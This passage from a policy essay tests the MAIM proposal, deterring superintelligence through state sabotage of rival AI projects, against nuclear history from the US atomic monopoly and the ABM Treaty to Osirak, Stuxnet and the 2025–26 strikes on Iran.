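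The early nuclear powers also had time to build forces that could retaliate. The Soviet Union could not be confident of retaliating against the United States until well into the 1960s, more than a decade after its first test. Rehman thinks AI may change the balance of power more slowly than the atomic bomb did, because countries took years or decades to absorb technologies with many uses, such as electricity. Bracken (2026) argues in *An AI-Driven Second Nuclear Age* that no technological advantage lasts very long, because rivals copy or counter it. If they are right, a country that falls behind has a chance to recover.

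Bracken, a retired Yale professor, does not find this reassuring. He expects the next 15 years to be more dangerous because AI will spread into nuclear forces and strategy, whatever policies governments choose. He compares AI that tracks missiles and submarines to a car insurer's phone app that learns a customer's habits well enough to tell when a teenager is driving. He sees AI more as a change to how existing nuclear weapons work than as a new kind of weapon. He expects governments to discover the dangers as they go, which would make Cold War experience a poor guide even to nuclear weapons.

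The means of sabotage may be harder to preserve than a nuclear arsenal. A missile in a silo will probably still work in ten years, but a flaw in a laboratory's network may disappear with the next software update. A government can also test a missile in public to show that its threat is real, whereas if it revealed a network flaw for the same purpose, it would lose the use of it. States practicing MAIM would therefore have to keep finding new ways into laboratories' networks without being able to prove that they had any.

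### Companies, and the cost of restraint

Private ownership of AI complicates threats on both sides. The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Risks* (2026) contrasts nuclear technology, which states controlled from the start, with AI, which private firms are driving. Rehman worries that important military technology could develop without the government's knowledge, and that a company might hack a foreign rival on its own and start a conflict. He also sees a gap in American deterrence that a rival might exploit, because Washington has not said which private laboratories it would defend. He suggests declaring some of them off limits.

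Company ownership of AI has one advantage for deterrence, which is that companies advertise their products and some publish their models, so rivals learn things that a military program would keep secret. This openness may not last, because the American government could use emergency powers to compel AI companies to support a war with China. Rehman recalls that it requisitioned railways during the Civil War and took control of merchant shipping during the Second World War.

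Nuclear weapons and AI probably differ most in how much a state loses by holding back. A nuclear weapon deters without being fired, so a government that never fires it gives up very little. AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* argues that the nuclear comparison emphasizes weapons too much and AI's economic potential too little. A country that leaves a powerful AI unused forgoes the medicines and economic growth it would have brought. This raises R, the loss from holding back in the earlier inequality, so a threat has to be larger to work.

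An unfinished nuclear program is a better model for an AI project than a finished arsenal, because it too can have civilian uses, serve a hidden purpose and advance in small steps. Power stations use uranium enriched to about 5 percent, and bombs usually need about 90 percent. But a country that has reached 60 percent has done about 99 percent of the enrichment work, so it can come very close to a bomb without doing anything unmistakably military.

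### Why the American monopoly did not lead to conquest

From 1945 to 1949, the United States was the only country with nuclear weapons. That monopoly is the closest historical case to the lead that many AI strategists fear. The United States did not use it to conquer anyone, and American leaders had little desire for another war.

They also lacked the means, since in mid-1948 the United States had only about 50 atomic bombs, none of them assembled. In May 1949 a military committee under General Hubert Harmon studied a plan to bomb 70 Soviet cities. It estimated that the attack would kill up to 2.7 million people and reduce Soviet industrial capacity by 30 to 40 percent, but would not by itself force a surrender. The Soviet army could still have overrun much of Western Europe. The American monopoly also did not stop the Soviet Union from blockading West Berlin in 1948.

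The American nuclear monopoly is only weak evidence that a country with a superintelligence would hold back. American leaders had good moral and political reasons for restraint, but they never had to weigh those reasons against an easy victory, which a superintelligence might offer.

Some people draw the opposite lesson, that a monopoly is more dangerous than a balance. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *The AI Trilemma*, Sebastian Mallaby suggests that somewhat more powerful Chinese AI might be stabilizing, and cites nuclear history in support. The United States was the only country with the bomb when it carried out the only nuclear attacks in war, but it was already fighting the enemy it attacked, at the end of a world war. By contrast, Hatz's review describes a model of technology races in which closely matched competitors are particularly dangerous. A balance may make an attack less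 attractive once both sides have the technology, but make the race to get it more reckless.

Several prominent people wanted to act before the Soviet Union caught up. *Superintelligence Strategy* says that the philosopher Bertrand Russell proposed preventive nuclear strikes, though historians disagree about how far he went. For much of this period he wanted to threaten Moscow with war unless it accepted international control of atomic energy, which would have been compellence. In September 1950, a year after the monopoly ended, the Air Force suspended General Orvil Anderson, who had told a reporter that he could destroy the Soviet atomic sites in a week. Truman publicly rejected preventive war.

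The Soviet response is harder to reconcile with MAIM. *Superintelligence Strategy* predicts that a state will disable a rival's project rather than accept the rival's dominance. Stalin faced an American project that threatened such dominance, and his spies had access to it. They stole the design of the plutonium bomb, and Soviet scientists copied it. There is no sign that the Soviets seriously tried to sabotage the American program. Stalin's options were limited, since the two countries were allies until 1945 and Soviet bombers could not have attacked American laboratories effectively. Still, a country that is behind in AI may also prefer stealing a model to destroying it, especially if it can catch up quickly.

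In 1946 the United States proposed the Baruch Plan, under which an international body would have controlled all dangerous nuclear activity. According to a study in Hatz's review, Moscow rejected the plan as an attempt to preserve American dominance. Beijing would probably view an American proposal to freeze AI while the United States is ahead in much the same way.

### The treaty that kept both sides vulnerable

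The 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty is the precedent that supporters of MAIM most want to copy. It banned nationwide missile defenses and allowed each side two sites with up to 100 interceptors apiece. A 1974 amendment cut the limit to one site. The aim was to keep the United States and the Soviet Union open to retaliation, so that neither would be tempted to strike first. *Superintelligence Strategy* proposes similar understandings against fortifying data centers.

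It took years to persuade Soviet leaders that missile defenses could be dangerous. When McNamara and President Johnson made this argument at a summit in 1967, Premier Alexei Kosygin replied that defense was moral and offense immoral. By the time the two countries signed the ABM Treaty in 1972, limiting missile defenses meant giving up little, because the defenses worked badly and each side already had a large force that could retaliate. According to the study in Hatz's review that explains the failure of the Baruch Plan, the Non-Proliferation Treaty similarly became possible only after the superpowers were vulnerable to each other. Also according to the study, the major powers are unlikely to agree on AI until they share an idea of what a stable balance would look like.

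Satellites could also check compliance with the ABM Treaty because missile defenses need enormous radars that take years to build. In 1983 American satellites spotted one near Krasnoyarsk, in Siberia, and in 1989 the Soviet government admitted that the radar violated the treaty.

A treaty against underground data centers might work in the same way. *Superintelligence Strategy* estimates that these would take three to five times as long to build as ordinary ones, so a rival would have plenty of time to notice. But satellites cannot show whether a laboratory has repaired its software or started checking its employees more carefully. Laboratories also need those measures against criminals, whereas missile defense had hardly any civilian use. An agreement modeled on the ABM Treaty could therefore keep data centers exposed to missiles but not reliably to hacking, which MAIM's supporters would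 much rather use.

The ABM Treaty lasted 30 years. The United States withdrew in 2002 because it wanted defenses against countries the treaty had not been meant to address, such as North Korea. Fear that terrorists will steal AI could put similar pressure on an agreement to leave data centers exposed.

### Attacks on nuclear programs

Hendrycks and Khoja liken MAIM to American preemption of Iran's nuclear program, so attacks on nuclear programs are a fair test of their proposal.

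| Program | Damage | Estimated delay | What the target did next |
|---|---|---|---|
| China, 1963–64 | None, because the United States decided not to attack | None | Tested a bomb in October 1964 |
| Iraq, 1981 | Israel destroyed an unfinished reactor | Disputed | Started a larger, secret program |
| Iran, about 2009–10 | Stuxnet broke about 1,000 centrifuges | Almost none to two years | Replaced them and installed thousands more |
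| Iran, June 2025 | Israel and the United States badly damaged the main sites | A few months to two years | Kept inspectors out of the bombed sites |
| Iran, 2026 | The same two countries struck again during a war | Unclear | Apparently kept its enriched uranium |

The Chinese case most resembles a confrontation between great powers over AI. In July 1963 President Kennedy's envoy in Moscow, Averell Harriman, sounded out Nikita Khrushchev about joint action against the Chinese program, and Khrushchev showed no interest. American officials also studied air strikes and sabotage by agents from Taiwan. A State Department analyst, Robert Johnson, argued that an attack would only delay the program, and that a Chinese bomb would not change the balance enough to justify the risk of attacking. In September 1964, President Johnson's advisers decided they would rather let China test a bomb than launch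 an unprovoked attack.

The test came a month later, sooner than American intelligence had expected. Analysts had also assumed that the first Chinese bomb would use plutonium, but it used uranium, so an attack on the plutonium plant might have left the bomb's uranium supply intact. In 1969, when China already had nuclear weapons, Soviet officials asked how Washington would react if they struck Chinese nuclear sites, but like the United States, the Soviet Union did not attack.

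In June 1981 Israeli aircraft destroyed the Osirak reactor near Baghdad, which France had supplied and Iraq had not yet started to operate. France never rebuilt it. Supporters of the raid say it delayed an Iraqi bomb by years. The political scientist Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer, who studied Iraqi sources, found that the raid pushed Iraq onto a slower technical route but also led Saddam Hussein to start a secret weapons program. Dan Reiter writes that the program grew from about 400 scientists and technicians to 7,000. Iraq still had no bomb ten years later, when it lost the Gulf War and inspectors dismantled the program.

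Israel had more success with a later raid, in 2007, when it destroyed a reactor in Syria. Syria never rebuilt it and fell into civil war four years later. The reactor was secret and Syria had little else in its nuclear program, so one raid removed nearly the whole program. An AI project with a single data center and no copies elsewhere would be similarly vulnerable, but the leading American and Chinese companies have many data centers.

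Stuxnet is the model for the covert sabotage that MAIM would use first. The United States and Israel are widely thought to have created this malware, though neither has admitted it. It changed the speed of centrifuges at Iran's Natanz enrichment plant until they broke, while showing the operators normal readings. Some American officials estimated that it delayed Iran's nuclear program by 18 months to two years. The researcher Ivanka Barzashka argued that the effect was much smaller, because Iran's ability to enrich uranium kept growing. By 2013 Iran had about 19,000 centrifuges, more than twice as many as before the attack.

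Stuxnet stayed secret until 2010, when security companies exposed it after it had spread to computers around the world. American officials later blamed Iran for cyberattacks on American banks, and many analysts saw those attacks as a response to Stuxnet and sanctions. If so, Iran answered an attack on its nuclear program with a counter-value attack on the American economy.

### The strikes on Iran in 2025 and 2026

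In June 2025 Israel and the United States bombed Iran's main nuclear sites, at Natanz, Fordow and Isfahan. President Trump said the strikes had "obliterated" the sites. An early assessment by American military intelligence estimated that they had delayed Iran's nuclear program by only a few months, while the Pentagon said in July that the delay was up to two years. Part of the disagreement is about what to measure. Rebuilding everything would take years, but Iran could make material for a bomb much sooner if it still had enriched uranium and a small hidden plant.

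Nobody outside Iran has been able to settle the question. A year after the strikes, Iran still had not told the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) what had happened to the sites or the uranium there, according to *IAEA calls on Iran to 're-engage' as West pressures it with resolution* (Murphy, 2026). *IAEA has been unable to inspect Iran's nuclear facilities hit in war* (Associated Press, 2026) quotes a confidential IAEA report in which the agency wrote that it was "unable to discharge its safeguards responsibilities."

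The war that began in February 2026 brought more strikes. In August, Jakes (2026) reported in the New York Times article *Trump Vowed to Thwart Iran’s Nuclear Program. Here’s Where That Stands* that the conflict might have slowed the program but had not stopped it. In February the IAEA had estimated that the store at Isfahan held about 970 pounds of uranium enriched to 60 percent, enough for nine or ten bombs after a few weeks of further processing. Ellie Geranmayeh of the European Council on Foreign Relations told the paper that "the capability is largely still there."

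Other experts estimate that Iran could build a bomb in under a year, according to Ynet's *חמשת חודשי המלחמה לא עצרו את הגרעין האיראני* (2026). The Israeli report adds that American intelligence thinks Iran can still reach the uranium at Isfahan. The estimate of under a year is compatible with the estimate of a few weeks, because the shorter one covers only enriching the uranium with working centrifuges, and building a bomb would take longer. Inspectors cannot check how many centrifuges still work.

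Iran has not given up its nuclear ambitions, though it is hard to say whether it is pursuing them harder. Al-Monitor's *Could Iran's nuclear ambitions harden as war escalates?* (2026) describes alarm over Pickaxe Mountain, a site that Trump has repeatedly threatened to strike. In October, Murphy's *The status of Iran's uranium enrichment programme* (2026) reported that Vice President JD Vance wanted a "meaningful" reduction in Iran's capacity to enrich uranium as a condition for ending the war. It was not clear what Vance meant, but after seven months of war Washington may have been asking for less than in 2025, when it demanded that Iran stop enriching altogether.

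In 2015, Iran accepted much stricter limits without a war. Under a deal with the United States and five other powers, it cut its centrifuges from about 19,000 to about 6,000 and gave inspectors more access. The United States estimated that this lengthened the time Iran would need to make material for one bomb from two or three months to about a year. Iran kept to the main limits until 2019, a year after Trump withdrew from the deal. Sanctions and the possibility of an attack probably helped produce the agreement, which supports Hendrycks and Khoja's view that pressure can lead to inspections. But after Iran was attacked, it barred inspectors from the damaged sites.

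### Which history fits AI better

Attacks on nuclear programs are a better guide than MAD to what sabotage would do to an AI project. In both cases, the attacker has to act on incomplete intelligence before the project succeeds, and the target can start again. The attacks on nuclear programs usually caused a delay of uncertain length, with Syria the main exception. Iraq and Iran rebuilt or expanded their programs and hid more of them.

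Delaying a rival may be enough for MAIM to work, because Hendrycks and Khoja want it to hold back superintelligence only for some years, until states can move to a more stable arrangement that they can verify. By that standard, an attack that sets a rival back two years succeeds even if the rival never gives up.

But the target's reaction can cancel the delay. Suppose a project needs four more years and an attack destroys 18 months of work. If the government then doubles its pace, it finishes in two years and nine months, 15 months earlier than if nobody had attacked. Any increase in pace above about 38 percent would leave the attacker worse off. Iraq's experience suggests, however, that adding staff does not speed up a project proportionally. A country already racing to superintelligence might also have little room to go faster. The danger is greater with a commercial project that a government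 had mostly ignored, because an attack could turn it into a national priority.

Two technical differences make AI easier to sabotage than uranium enrichment. Iran put centrifuges inside a mountain, which would be much harder to do with a large, hot data center. AI developers also depend on a few suppliers of advanced chips, so they could struggle to replace destroyed hardware. Iraq's loss of the Osirak reactor lasted partly because it could not get another from France. But a finished model is harder to destroy than Iran's single stock of highly enriched uranium, because a laboratory can copy the model onto hard drives and keep them anywhere.

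The record of attacks also leaves out governments that gave up their nuclear weapons programs without being attacked. South Korea in the 1970s and Taiwan in the 1980s did so under American pressure. Both depended on the United States for their security, so Washington could threaten to withdraw protection they valued more than a bomb. This is the best evidence that threats can stop a dangerous project, but neither China nor the United States depends on the other for its security.

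MAD is the better guide to whether an attack would happen. Israel and the United States bombed nuclear programs in countries that had no nuclear weapons, but no nuclear power has openly bombed another's program. Iraq did fire Scud missiles at Israel's Dimona nuclear site in 1991, but Iraq had no nuclear weapons and was already under heavy bombing. *Superintelligence Strategy* accepts that MAIM would exist alongside MAD. If China and the United States behave as nuclear powers have in the past, they will probably spy on each other's AI projects and perhaps sabotage them in secret, but not launch missile strikes. Stuxnet would then be the most relevant precedent, and it delayed Iran's nuclear program by two years at most.
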